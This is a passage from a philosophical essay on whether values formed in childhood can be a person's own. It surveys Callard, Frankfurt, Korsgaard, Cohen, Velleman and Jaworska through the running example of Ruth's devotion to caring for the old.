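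She and Noggle may be using "own" in different senses. Edgar has no other self, which is a good reason to attribute his cruelty to him and to keep away from him, but a much weaker reason to say that he governs himself when he acts on that cruelty. Noggle's account does cover first values, but it involves little self-creation at that stage, since Edgar became the person who has these values largely through what his father did.

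### Aspiration

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) argues that accounts like Noggle's leave no room for working at caring about something new, which people do all the time. She traces the omission to a dilemma she finds in Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has not really changed. If they do not, they came by accident or from outside, and she did not change herself.

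Suppose a woman who cares about her health comes to value running. If she values it because it is good for her health, she has only worked out what her old values implied. If she used to hate running, she had to choose between giving up her hatred and caring less about her health. Either her old values determined which mattered more, and she has again created no new value, or they did not, and her choice was arbitrary. Callard thinks approving of the new value would not help, because a person can endorse only what she already values.

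Some choices that look like self-creation avoid the dilemma only because the person already holds the value they act on. Callard discusses the philosopher Jean Hampton's example of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents discouraged him, he made a great deal of money on Wall Street, and one day he left for clown school. He needed courage, but he did not have to learn to value anything, because he already loved clowning at the start of Hampton's story.

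Callard answers the dilemma by restating it as two requirements. The Continuity Requirement is that the standards for either the earlier or the later self must depend on the standards for the other. Otherwise the change is an accident. The Novelty Requirement is that the later self must have some value that does not depend on the earlier self's values.

Continuity and novelty conflict only if the earlier self has to set the standard for the later one. Joseph Raz pictures it that way when he compares taking up a goal to making a promise that one's later self has a duty to keep. In the cases Callard has in mind, the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up to it. This connects the two selves, as continuity requires, even though the new value does not come from the old ones.

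She calls this aspiration, and one of her main examples is learning to love classical music. Someone at a concert gets an inkling that there is more in the music than she can hear. She has not deduced this from anything she already valued, but it is not a whim either, since she can tell that she is missing something. She takes a class and tries to please the teacher. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot back out and see a film, and once there she pinches herself to stay awake. A music lover would not need to do these things. They make sense as the efforts of someone learning to love music, and she will be able to explain them fully only once she loves it.

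This does not require the future to cause the past. Her present desires cause her to go to concerts, and going to concerts causes her to hear more. Whether those desires were good ones, and whether she was making progress, depends on the later self. Callard argues that even if we say the music itself guides her, we are still judging the earlier stage by the later one. Pinching oneself is normally a sign of not appreciating music, and we can count it as a response to the music's value only because we see it as a step towards appreciating it.

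A recruit to a cult might also begin with an inkling, work hard to see what the older members see, and end by approving of every step. If the later self sets the standard, his approval seems to justify the whole process. This is a serious problem if we want to know whether he was wise, but less serious if we want to know whether his new values are his own work, since a person can also acquire foolish values through their own effort.

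Strawson could ask why the woman at the concert followed up her inkling when the man in the next seat did not. Perhaps she is more patient, or more anxious to be cultivated, and she is not ultimately responsible for either trait. Aspiration therefore does not give her ultimate responsibility for loving music. Callard says she is not discussing moral responsibility, and claims only that an aspirant's new value is the aspirant's own work.

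### First values

Callard does not claim that people aspire to their first values. She accepts that many of our values date from when other people managed our ethical development, and her best examples are passions that people acquire after leaving home. An infant has no inkling that she is missing something, has no conflict of the kind Kane describes, and is not yet practising anything in Aristotle's sense.

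But a child may take an active part in acquiring a value well before she can judge it. Callard says that parents and teachers cannot usually change what someone values unless that person participates, and this could be true of an eight-year-old. Suppose that when Ruth was eight, her aunt told her off for hurrying an old man through his soup. Ruth could not see why it mattered, but she admired her aunt, so she copied the way her aunt sat and waited. Ruth got bored, and tried again the next day. By twelve she had noticed that the old man talked when nobody hurried him, and had begun to want to hear what he said.

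Ruth could not have weighed patience against other ways of treating people at any point in those four years, so her commitment to it is still formative. Yet she worked at it, guided by something she only half understood, much as Callard's music student does. Copp is right that a small child can neither prevent her values from forming nor decide to allow them, but this may be true only of her earliest values.

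At eight, Ruth already wanted her aunt's approval and disliked seeing people upset, and she had done nothing to acquire either feeling. Noggle can say that these feelings were hers, because they belonged to the only self she had, but not that she made them. The sceptic is right that every life begins with feelings the person did not create. But this counts against Ruth's later devotion being her own only if a person must make the materials as well as the result, and we do not ask that of a carpenter, who made neither the tree nor her own hands. The comparison is imperfect, because a carpenter exists apart from her wood, and it is doubtful that Ruth existed apart from her first attachments.

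## Endorsement: making a given value one's own by accepting it

Nobody can create her own first values, but a person may still be able to accept them. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of ownership on acceptance and revised it for more than thirty years.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

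Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". It may be clever at getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. He compares three addicts, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so he can truthfully say that it moves him against his will. The wanton addict does not care whether he acts on his craving. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

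The willing addict resembles a person deeply marked by her upbringing, because he would still have his craving if he stopped wanting it. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, explains that the addict is morally responsible for taking the drug because he acts freely. He still lacks free will, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on. Frankfurt therefore allows that people can be responsible for acting on desires they could not get rid of.

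Frankfurt counts small children as wantons, so on his view Ruth at four had neither accepted nor rejected her devotion. This puts him closer to Abdullayeva than to Noggle, who thinks a child's initial attitudes are authentic from the start.

### Identification and wholeheartedness

In later papers Frankfurt writes mostly of identification. In one example, a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but notices that he also has a spiteful wish to injure him. The man sides with the first desire and refuses to consider acting on the second. According to Frankfurt, as quoted in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016), the man may still feel spiteful, but he is no longer undecided between two desires, and the conflict is now between him and his spite.

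According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt holds that a person can identify with a desire she does not approve of, or one she considers trivial. Endorsing a value, in the sense of approving of it on reflection, is therefore only one way of identifying with it.

People can also be divided about which desire to side with. Levine, in *Freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe conflict of this kind leaves a person a "helpless bystander to the forces that move him." A wholehearted person may want to go back to sleep when the bell rings, but she has no doubt about which desire she wants to act on.

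When Scanlon reread these papers, he noticed that their emphasis had shifted over twenty-five years. The early ones are about when a desire belongs to someone in a way that makes her answerable for acting on it. The later ones present wholeheartedness as good in itself, a kind of psychic health.

### Taking responsibility for one's character

Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, the first of his two Tanner Lectures at Stanford, describes the feelings and impulses that people find in themselves as raw material. He thinks a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it, which she does by identifying with some of her attitudes and not others, whether or not she caused herself to have them. He therefore rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters so far as they helped to cause them.

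Frankfurt also thinks that someone can cause a trait and later stop being responsible for it. Suppose a man trained himself at school to be sarcastic, and at forty he renounces the habit and struggles conscientiously against it. On this view, which those close to him may find too lenient, he is still responsible for having started the habit, but not for its persistence or for the remarks that slip out.

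The lecture contrasts accepted motives, which a person gives some place among her priorities, with outlawed ones, which she gives none. Accepting a motive, even as a low priority, gives her a reason to do what would satisfy it. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes to him unexpectedly. The desire is real, and firing his pistol might satisfy it, but he denies that this gives him even a weak reason to fire. If an outlawed desire proves irresistible, he writes, its power over the person is only that of a tyrant.

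People never judge most of their motives in this way. Frankfurt calls identification with the contents of one's own mind "the default condition", and thinks it usually happens so easily that people do not notice it.

### Korsgaard's test

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role. A person who feels a desire can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks the person answers by consulting her practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself", such as being someone's mother, a nurse or a Catholic. A desire fails the test if she could not act on it and still value herself under that description. Ruth, tempted to sleep through the bell, might find that she could not do so and still think of herself as someone who looks after people.

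Korsgaard accepts that people acquire many of these identities by accident of birth. They can question an identity and sometimes give it up, but they could not give up all of them and still have reasons to do anything. She argues that this need for reasons comes from being human. Anyone who values a particular identity must therefore value her own humanity and, Korsgaard thinks, everyone else's. Identities that conflict with valuing humanity in this way fail the test.

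The political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied, in the same book, with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and despises himself when he is tempted to go soft. The Mafioso seems to pass Korsgaard's test easily. Korsgaard answered that he has a real obligation to keep his code, but that if he went on asking why it mattered, he would arrive at the value of humanity and have to give up the role. Reflection probably doesn't have to lead everyone there. If it doesn't, her test only shows which identities a person can live with, and Noggle's Edgar, the crime boss's son, could pass it too.

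### The argument

Frankfurt and Korsgaard both offer materials for an argument about formative commitments:

1. A person can step back from one of her motives and accept or reject it.
2. Her answer settles where she stands, which the motive by itself does not.
3. A motive that she accepts without reservation is therefore wholly her own, whatever first produced it.
4. She can accept a formative commitment without reservation.
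5. A formative commitment can therefore become wholly her own.

Defenders of the historical view object to the words "whatever first produced it". Some other objections do not depend on a person's history.

### Whether people can step back from what formed them

*The Problem of Rational Final Ends* observes that values can be so ingrained that people see them as part of the world rather than as part of their own outlook. Ruth may never think "I value patience with the old". She may simply see an old man whom nobody should hurry, and it is hard to accept or reject a value one has never noticed.

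But if she visits a hospital where the nurses finish their lunch before answering a call, and sees that nobody else is shocked, she may notice her own standard and realise that people can lack it. Frankfurt also thinks that a higher-order response need not be especially thoughtful, and that people often form one "on the run". This makes the premise easier to believe, although hurried, half-conscious acceptance is weaker evidence of what a person would think after careful consideration.

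### Why acceptance should count for more than the desire

In 1975 the American philosopher Gary Watson raised what has become the standard objection to Frankfurt, that a second-order desire is just another desire. If an addict's wish to be free of his craving has more authority than the craving, something must give it that authority. If that is a third-order desire, it would need a fourth to support it, and so on. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, but Watson replied that stopping there was arbitrary.

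Frankfurt answered with a comparison to arithmetic, which Peeters sets out. Someone adds up a column of figures, checks the sum and gets the same result. She could keep checking for ever, but stopping is not arbitrary, because she has found no conflict and expects none. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it. If a person's decision in favour of a desire is itself what makes the desire fully his own, as Frankfurt says, there was no earlier fact about ownership for his checking to discover.

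By 1992 Frankfurt was relying instead on satisfaction, a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Satisfaction is not a further attitude, so it needs no endorsement of its own. Peeters thinks this is too weak because it conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. A heavily sedated patient would also count as satisfied, since they have no inclination to change anything.

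The default condition is a better answer to Watson's regress, which begins only if a motive needs approval before it can be a person's own. Under the default condition, a person's motives are her own unless she objects to them, so the regress doesn't begin.

This does not explain why her objection should prevail when she does object. Watson himself proposed that people have values as well as desires, and that the addict's resistance expresses what he thinks worth doing. But in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) he conceded that people may freely do something they do not value as best. The American philosopher Michael Bratman suggests that a person's policies about which desires to act on are what count, because they give her life continuity by guiding her plans and linking what she does now to what she decided earlier. The addict's policy of staying clean does this and his craving does not,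 which gives a reason for siding with him against the craving that does not depend on ranking one desire above another.

### Whether rejecting a motive makes it someone else's

Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, but he acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred. In *Identification and Identity*, David Velleman argues that this response made him ill and that Harry Frankfurt recommends something very similar. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas a person can refuse to identify with a desire without hiding it from himself.

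Scanlon gives the less dramatic example of a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter. He doesn't think of them when he makes plans with other people, so he has learnt to stop and consider them before agreeing to anything. She may well appreciate the effort and still regret that he needs to make it. Scanlon concludes that unreflective reactions also belong to a person, at least when others are judging him as a friend or a spouse. He treats the question of what makes a desire fully someone's own, in the sense that it is part of who he is, as a separate one.

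These examples suggest that rejecting a motive does not always rid people of it, or of the discredit it brings them. But the argument about formative commitments depends only on the claim that accepting a motive without reservation is enough to make it one's own. That could be true even if people also own some motives they reject.

The Rat Man's case raises a different doubt about that claim, because if he had told his friends that he loved his father without reservation, he might have been sincere but mistaken. Frankfurt agrees that people are often wrong about themselves, and says that the truth about a person's will does not depend on what that person thinks or wishes it to be. Ruth could therefore mistakenly believe that she is wholehearted.

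It is also unclear how much inner harmony a person needs for a value to be their own. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises wholeheartedness as a model of personal integrity for treating unity as psychologically healthy and consistency as an ethical ideal. If Ruth sometimes envies her sister's free evenings and wonders whether she should have chosen them, she has a reservation, but it would be odd to conclude that her work is only partly hers. The argument is more plausible if "without reservation" rules out only doubts serious enough to make a person want to be rid of the commitment.

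### Whether a value can approve of itself

Callard uses an example to support her claim that people can endorse only what they already value. Suppose a woman has exactly three values (devotion, honesty and independence) and wants to know whether devotion is worth having. If she relies on her devotion to answer, she has, in Callard's phrase, put her finger on the scales. She could instead ask whether someone who valued only honesty and independence should also value devotion. That is a fair question, but it is about somebody else, since she values all three.

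She might ask whether her devotion fits with her other values. Callard allows that a woman may realise in this way that caring about her appearance detracts from her commitment to equality. But the woman has then only reached a judgement about what she ought to value. She still cares about her appearance, and changing that would take further work.

If Callard is right, endorsement does not create values. This is compatible with the argument about formative commitments, because there the person already has the value and the question is whether it can become her own. Callard accepts that endorsement is real. She thinks people can assess their desires and habits in light of their values, and that the difficulty arises only when they try to assess the values themselves.

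Callard's argument does raise the question of what Ruth adds to her devotion by approving of it. Her approval would mean nothing if holding a value guaranteed approving of it, but people sometimes turn against a value they still hold, as Callard's own example shows and as Ruth does in variant C. When Ruth asks in variant B whether her devotion fits with the rest of what she cares about, the answer could be no. Her approval is therefore informative, though less so than the approval of someone with no stake in the matter.

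### Whether the judge came from the same upbringing

Ruth tests her devotion against her other values, but she learned most of those from the people who taught her devotion. A critic might say that her approval of it is only a product of the same upbringing.

Frankfurt denies that anyone could do what this critic seems to want. Someone who suspended all her convictions to be neutral would have no way to begin asking what she should care about. But a person can still correct her views a few at a time. She may find that two things she cares about conflict, as worldly success and peace of mind often do, and learn which matters more to her by finding out what each involves. She may also discover that something she loves is not what she thought. Callard uses Otto Neurath's image, popular among philosophers, of sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea. She adds that they could turn a rowing boat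 into a much larger ship if they replaced enough planks.

An upbringing also usually contains more than one standard. The elders may have taught Ruth to tell the truth, and also that women who are tired should not complain. If she is tired and a neighbour asks how she is, she cannot do both. She may decide that honesty matters more, and then begin to notice how tired the other women are. The elders gave her both standards, but they did not decide which one she would use to judge the other.

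Testing values one at a time works less well when the values support one another. If a community teaches that devotion is the highest virtue, that doubting this is a kind of pride, and that people outside are secretly miserable, each belief makes the others seem more reasonable. A person could examine each in turn and never find a conflict. She needs an experience the community did not arrange, such as a friendship with an outsider who is plainly happy.

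Even then, the critic has shown only that her judgement might be mistaken. To show that it is not hers, he would have to claim that a judgement is a person's own only if its standards did not come from her upbringing. Nobody's first standards meet that condition, so he would again be requiring people to create themselves.

### Cohen's problem

The worry about mistakes needs a separate answer. In "Paradoxes of Conviction", a chapter of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He later noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he was fairly sure that he would have rejected it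 too if he had gone there. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Cohen thought the same was true of religious and political convictions, including his own. His parents had brought him up as a Communist in Montreal, and he remained an egalitarian all his life. He imagines twins raised apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet and argue, each can see that he would have held the other's view if they had changed places. Cohen asks how either can keep his belief without some reason to think his own grounds are better than his brother's. Yet he could not believe that everyone who keeps such convictions is irrational, and he left the puzzle unsolved.

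Philosophers now discuss this as the problem of irrelevant influences, meaning influences on a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. Roger White (not the White who described Dutiful David) argues in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that learning of such an influence does not by itself undermine a belief. Someone may know about a battle only because she missed a train and read a plaque at the station, but the plaque is still good evidence. White thinks the unsettling cases worry us for more familiar reasons, such as the existence of equally capable people who disagree. On his view, if Cohen ought to be less confident, it is because the philosophers at Harvard disagree with him, and the fact that he might have been one of them adds little.

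In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova argues that people have to revise a belief only if they learn of a good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. Lacking an independent reason to think themselves reliable is not enough. If it were, they would have to stop trusting their eyes, since nobody can check eyesight in general without relying on the senses.

This affects how Ruth should respond to learning where her values came from. Suppose she learns that the community began nursing its old at home because it could not afford a hospital, and only later taught that this was the best way to care for them. She then has some reason to doubt that teaching, because the elders would have adopted the practice whether or not it was best. But if she learns only that a city upbringing would have given her different moral views, then on Vavova's account this alone does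 not oblige her to change her mind. If she sets aside all her moral beliefs to be impartial, she cannot tell which upbringing would have misled her.

Cohen's twins may still find this too lenient, since each can reason in the same way and at least one of them is wrong. Miriam Schoenfield, in *Permission to Believe* (2014), argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable opinion. If so, Ruth's upbringing may have given her one reasonable view, and a different upbringing another. The twins could then both be rational, although they could not both be right.

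### Being mine and being justified

Cohen's problem is whether he is justified in his convictions, which is a different question from whether they are his. If he had decided that his egalitarianism was no better supported than its rivals, he would have had reason to hold it less firmly, but not to think that it belonged to someone else. People can also own values that nobody could justify, as Edgar may own his cruelty. And someone can be fully justified in thinking that regular exercise is worthwhile and still have no interest in it.

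The two questions affect each other in practice. Suppose a man accepts his religion only because he believes it is true. If he learns something that makes him doubt it, he will probably have reservations about living by it, and he may stop being wholehearted. The discovery would then make the religion less fully his by weakening his acceptance of it.

How closely the two questions are related also depends on what makes things important. Frankfurt thinks that things are important to a person only because of what she cares about, and that once she understands herself and the things she cares about as well as she can, she has nothing further to get right about her ends. He calls this attitude "mature confidence" and compares it to the confidence Descartes needed in his own mind before he could rely on his reasoning. Korsgaard brings the two questions closer together, because an identity that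 passes her test gives a person genuine reasons. Cohen's problem is more serious for someone who believes that values hold independently of what anyone cares about, since she might accept a value wholeheartedly and still be wrong.

Cohen's problem might threaten three parts of Ruth's devotion. She believes that old people are happier at home, which evidence could confirm or refute. She believes that the young owe them this care, which is a moral conviction like those of the twins. She is also attached to the old man next door. If she had grown up in a city, she would have been attached to someone else, but that gives her no reason to think she is mistaken about him.

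### Ruth A, B and C

In variant A, Ruth has never examined her devotion, but she is not a wanton. She thinks badly of herself when she has been short with someone, so she already wants patience to move her and irritation not to. On Frankfurt's account, her devotion is hers by default. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* gives stronger support for calling it hers, arguing that autonomy depends on acting from substantive commitments and care, and that no procedure of rational reflection confers it. Korsgaard would probably say that Ruth has a practical identity she has not yet tested. Ruth might turn out to have serious reservations if somebody asked her the right question, and until then nobody, including Ruth, can be sure that she is wholehearted.

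Variant B fits the argument best, because Ruth knows other ways of treating the old and does not want to lose her devotion. Callard's argument shows that her approval did not create that devotion. Cohen's argument gives her some reason to be less certain that families who pay strangers are doing wrong, but she could give up that opinion and remain just as devoted.

In variant C, it matters what Ruth does about her disapproval. If she fights her devotion and loses whenever the bell rings, she resembles the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt would call the devotion an outlaw. But she may have stopped fighting years ago. Frankfurt says people can consent to their motives "in weary resignation", which seems to imply that her devotion became hers when she grew too tired to resist it. He could reply that she has only given up hope of changing, as a prisoner may stop trying the door without consenting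 to stay. We would need to know whether she is willing for the devotion to represent her, which she may not know herself.

Either way, the old man's family could reasonably think Ruth kind, since his fear still strikes her as a reason to get up even though she judges that she should not be doing this work. Bratman's suggestion makes it harder to assume that her disapproval settles where she stands. It supports the addict's resistance, because the resistance gives his life whatever order it has. But Ruth's care for the old has guided her plans since she was a girl, and her disapproval of it is recent and has changed very little of what she does.

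## Love and attachment: commitments that bind before any judgement

Accounts based on choice, self-creation or endorsement all require a person to do something before a value is fully hers. But parents come to love a newborn without comparing her with other babies or asking whether they approve of loving her. If a father told us he had weighed the matter and decided to love his daughter, we would wonder whether he loved her at all. Some philosophers conclude that a commitment can be a person's own before she has judged it, and Frankfurt thinks the commitments she cannot help having are the ones most fully hers.

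### Love that needs no reasons

In *Getting It Right*, the second of his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt describes love as concern for the existence and the good of something for its own sake. The concern is for that particular thing, so no substitute will do. A man whose dog has died, for example, does not get over the loss by buying a better dog. The lover takes the interests of what she loves as her own and suffers when it is harmed. Love is also involuntary, because nobody can start or stop loving merely by deciding to. A person can love almost anything in this sense, including a tradition or an ideal. But Frankfurt's essay *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* (1999) excludes the sense in which people love chocolate ice cream, and the lecture excludes infatuation and dependency.

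Ruth may therefore love both the old man next door and the practice of nursing old people at home. When he dies, she will nurse someone else because she loves the practice, but that person will not replace him.

Frankfurt holds that "love requires no reasons, and it can have anything as its cause." Parents usually see their children as valuable because they love them, not the other way round, and some parents love children in whom they can see no particular merit. Reasons follow from love, so once a mother loves her son, his need for help is already a reason for her to help him.

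If this is right, a love that began at age four lacks nothing that an adult's love has. A small child cannot assess whether her grandmother deserves her affection, but love does not require that assessment at any age.

Niko Kolodny disagrees, arguing in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that a parent does have a reason to love her daughter, namely that the girl is her daughter. This explains why we would find it strange if she felt the same devotion to a child she had passed once in the street. His view doesn't weaken Ruth's case, though, since a child can respond to the fact that someone is her grandmother long before she can ask how much such facts should matter.

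Frankfurt's best example of an unchosen concern may be the wish to stay alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people's projects give them their reason to go on living. Frankfurt replies that this describes someone who is seriously depressed, and that other people want projects because they expect to go on living and would rather not be bored. He thinks they love living, probably because of natural selection, and that this love gives them reasons without itself being based on reasons. Nobody chose it, but when a man jumps out of the way of a lorry, we still take the desire that moved him to be his own.

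### From "I cannot help caring" to "this is most fully mine"

At the Diet of Worms in 1521, Martin Luther refused to take back what he had written against the Church. According to printed reports, he said he could do no other, though he may never have used those words. He was physically able to recant, and it would have been much safer. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Frankfurt uses Luther to introduce volitional necessity, in which a person cannot bring themselves to will otherwise because of what they care about.

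Frankfurt distinguishes this kind of necessity from two others. One depends on a person's ambitions, as when a woman has to go to medical school because she wants to be a surgeon. The other is duty, which makes demands on people whatever their ambitions are. Luther appealed to his conscience, but duty alone doesn't explain why he could not act otherwise, since people often recognise a duty and find that they can ignore it quite comfortably.

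In *Identification and Identity*, David Velleman (2001) reconstructs how Frankfurt gets from such inabilities to the self. Just as the essence of a triangle consists of what it cannot lack, the essence of a person's will consists of what she cannot bring herself to do or give up. A phobia can also make an action impossible for someone, so Frankfurt adds that the person must endorse the motive that constrains her. But she might later reject that motive, in which case it would not be essential to her, so he also requires that she be unable to help endorsing it. A mother in this position cannot abandon her child or bring herself to try to become someone who could. Frankfurt concludes that such constraints define who she is, and that she acts autonomously when she acts from them.

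Being unable to act against a value can be a sign that the value is one's own. Suppose two bookkeepers handle a client's money. One considers stealing some every month and decides against it, while the other could never do it. Most people would say that honesty is more deeply part of the second. Frankfurt makes a similar point about Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Someone who calmly weighed the two and decided against destroying the world would already have shown that something was wrong with him.

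On Frankfurt's view, Ruth's lack of alternatives may show only how much her devotion matters to her. It looked like a defect in her devotion when the question was whether she had chosen to be devoted.

Luther's example does not quite cover values formed in childhood, because he formed his convictions as an adult after years of study. It shows at most that a commitment can be a person's own even if they cannot help having it. To apply the example to Ruth, we also have to accept that love is equally the lover's own whatever caused it, which defenders of the historical view deny.

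### Telling love from addiction

Frankfurt does not think that an addict's craving expresses who he is just because he cannot help having it. Compulsions and addictions may be stronger than love, but people submit to them unwillingly, and their power comes from outside the will. A wholehearted lover cannot help being on the side of her love, and its power is her own even if she cannot resist it.

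This works well for the unwilling addict, but less clearly for the willing addict of Frankfurt's early work, who is glad of his craving. Suppose he cannot help being glad and could not bring himself to accept an offered cure. He then seems to meet every condition for volitional necessity. Frankfurt could reply that the chemistry of addiction would sustain the craving even if the gladness disappeared. But hormones also help sustain a mother's love, which may well survive months in which she hates being a mother. A better reply is that the addict wants the drug for what it does for him, whereas love is concern for the good of something else. This separates addiction from love, but it replaces the test of whether the power comes from within the will with a test of what each person wants.

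People with mixed feelings are harder to classify. Frankfurt admits that often the most we can say is that part of a person loves something and part of her does not. To keep his discussion simple, he assumes that lovers never waver. His contrast between love and addiction therefore doesn't cover Ruth in variant C, who disapproves of her devotion.

Another of Frankfurt's examples, from *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993), is closer to Ruth's case. A mother decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give her child up for adoption. When the moment comes she cannot do it, although she still believes it would be best. Frankfurt treats this as a discovery about her will. If someone's will can be her own even when it goes against her judgement, then Ruth's disapproval does not by itself show that her devotion is alien to her.

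Much depends on how each woman feels about being unable to act on her judgement. The mother may be relieved, because she never wanted to be a person who could give her child away. Suppose a cousin offers Ruth a room in a distant town where no bell rings at night, and Ruth expects that after two years there she would no longer care. She might pack at once, reach the gate, and turn back in a panic that she despises, which would resemble addiction. Or she might refuse because the thought of not minding whether an old man is frightened horrifies her. She would then resemble the mother, however sincerely she condemns the practice. Someone who knew only that she had stayed could not tell which had happened.

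An account of love also has to allow for betrayal. Frankfurt says that people can betray what they love, and thereby themselves, through shallow self-indulgence. Murphy (2012), in *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity*, argues that Frankfurt's account cannot explain this on either of two readings of love's necessities. If love makes it impossible to act against the beloved, then anyone who does so did not really love. If love means only that the lover cannot stop caring, she can still act against the beloved, so love does not settle what she will do.

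The second reading seems closer to ordinary life. Ruth might once stay at a wedding dance even though she knew the old man was waiting for her, and be ashamed of it for years. Her shame would be good evidence that she loved him. But if people sometimes act against what they cannot help loving, then "I could not do otherwise" is true of fewer loves than Frankfurt suggests, and we should not require it for a love to be our own.

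### Velleman's doubts about an essential self

Frankfurt takes the idea of a volitional essence almost literally. He says that when Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter to save his expedition against Troy, he betrays something that defines him, that in a sense the person he was no longer exists, and that his story therefore cannot continue. Velleman points out that the story does continue, since Agamemnon comes home from the war and his wife murders him. Much of the legend's power depends on her killing the same man who sacrificed their daughter.

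Velleman makes the same complaint about the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who described himself as essentially a man of forty with two small sons and two ageing parents. By the time Velleman wrote, Wolff was in his sixties, his parents had died and his sons had grown up. A man may stop loving his wife, or become estranged from his parents, and still remember his earlier life as his own.

Velleman suspects that the idea of a volitional essence appeals to people because they wish it were true. Almost everyone who loves their parents is sometimes angry with them, and may fear that the anger will destroy the love. It would be comforting to believe that the love was part of their nature, because then they would not have to protect it. Ruth therefore has a reason to be careful in variant B when she says that she could never stop caring for the old. She may be reporting a limit of her will, or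 she may be reassuring herself.

Velleman also denies that acting from one's deepest motives is the same as governing oneself. The psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott described people with a "False Self", who laugh at whatever they think they are supposed to find funny and show concern where others expect it. Their behaviour does not come from what they really care about, yet if anything they have too much self-control. Velleman would call them inauthentic, but not because they lack autonomy.

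These objections are strong against the claim that a person would cease to exist if she lost what she loves most, but weaker against the claim that her loves are her own. A man's sense of humour is his own even though he would survive losing it. Velleman accepts that some concerns have authority for people because those concerns are central to their personalities. He thinks we can even call such concerns essential to a person's identity, if we mean that her picture of herself depends on them.

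### Caring without reflection

Frankfurt thinks love requires neither choice nor reasons, but he still thinks a person must be able to reflect on her own motives, so he counts small children as wantons. Jaworska (2007) argues in *Caring and Internality* that this is a mistake. She observes that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things, although the children cannot yet reflect on their motives and the patients may no longer be able to. She concludes that neither caring nor what she calls internality, a motive's being truly the person's own, depends on reflection or on judging that what one cares about is good.

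On her account, caring is a pattern of simpler emotions and desires. Someone who cares about a person is happy when that person does well and sad when he does badly. She is afraid when he is in danger, relieved when it passes and angry with anyone who carelessly hurts him, and she wants to help him. These responses have to occur reliably over time and in the right circumstances. They form one pattern because they all concern how the same thing is faring. If a girl was frightened when her brother fell into the pond but felt nothing when he climbed out, we would doubt that she had been frightened for him.

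Many strong and lasting emotions do not involve concern for the good of anyone or anything. A man who is terrified of spiders, for example, feels fear when he sees one and relief when it goes. A toddler may scream when her mother leaves the room because she wants to be picked up, which shows attachment but not yet concern for her mother. Suppose that at three she sees her mother crying, brings her a toy rabbit, watches her face, and cheers up only when her mother does. If she regularly does things like this, she probably cares about her mother, although she has never thought about whether she wants to. In *Development of Concern for Others* (1992), the psychologist Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues found that children begin to comfort people in distress between the ages of one and two. A single act of comforting could be imitation, so a regular pattern of such behavior is better evidence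 of concern.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska discussed people with dementia, including Dr B., a former academic with Alzheimer's disease who became attached to the research that the psychologist Steven Sabat was doing with him. He thought of it as a scientific project and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". Jaworska used the case to argue that people with the disease can go on valuing things after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. Similarly, a wife who no longer remembers her wedding may keep the same pattern of feeling towards her husband, growing anxious whenever he is late and brightening when he comes in.

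Jaworska still has to explain why such a pattern should count as the person's own when a craving might not. She builds on Bratman's point that policies give a life continuity, and thinks that caring does this without any plan. A child's worry about her mother in the morning makes sense of her relief in the afternoon, and both make sense of what she does the next day. Separate impulses do not connect in this way.

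If Jaworska is right, Ruth at four could already have owned a small part of her devotion, depending on what the trays meant to her. If she carried them because her mother told her to, or because an old woman gave her sugared almonds, she did not yet care about the people she was feeding. If she fretted when one of them was too ill to eat and asked about him at bedtime, she did care about them. Children can be devoted to somebody and forget him a few months later, but so can some adults, so if we doubt that a four-year-old's caring is stable enough to count for much, we might doubt theirs for the same reason.

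This account also changes how we see Variant C. Ruth worries about the old man when she stays away and is relieved to find him asleep, so she cares about him, and on this view her disapproval cannot make the caring alien. She may disapprove because she also cares about the women whose lives the practice uses up, in which case both sides of her conflict are her own.

Jaworska's account seems to let ugly motives count as a person's own too. A man who hates his neighbour regularly feels joy at the neighbour's losses and dismay at his successes, and this pattern may unify his life more than any love does. This is a drawback only if we expect the motives that are most a person's own to be her best ones.

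### Autonomy in the passive mode

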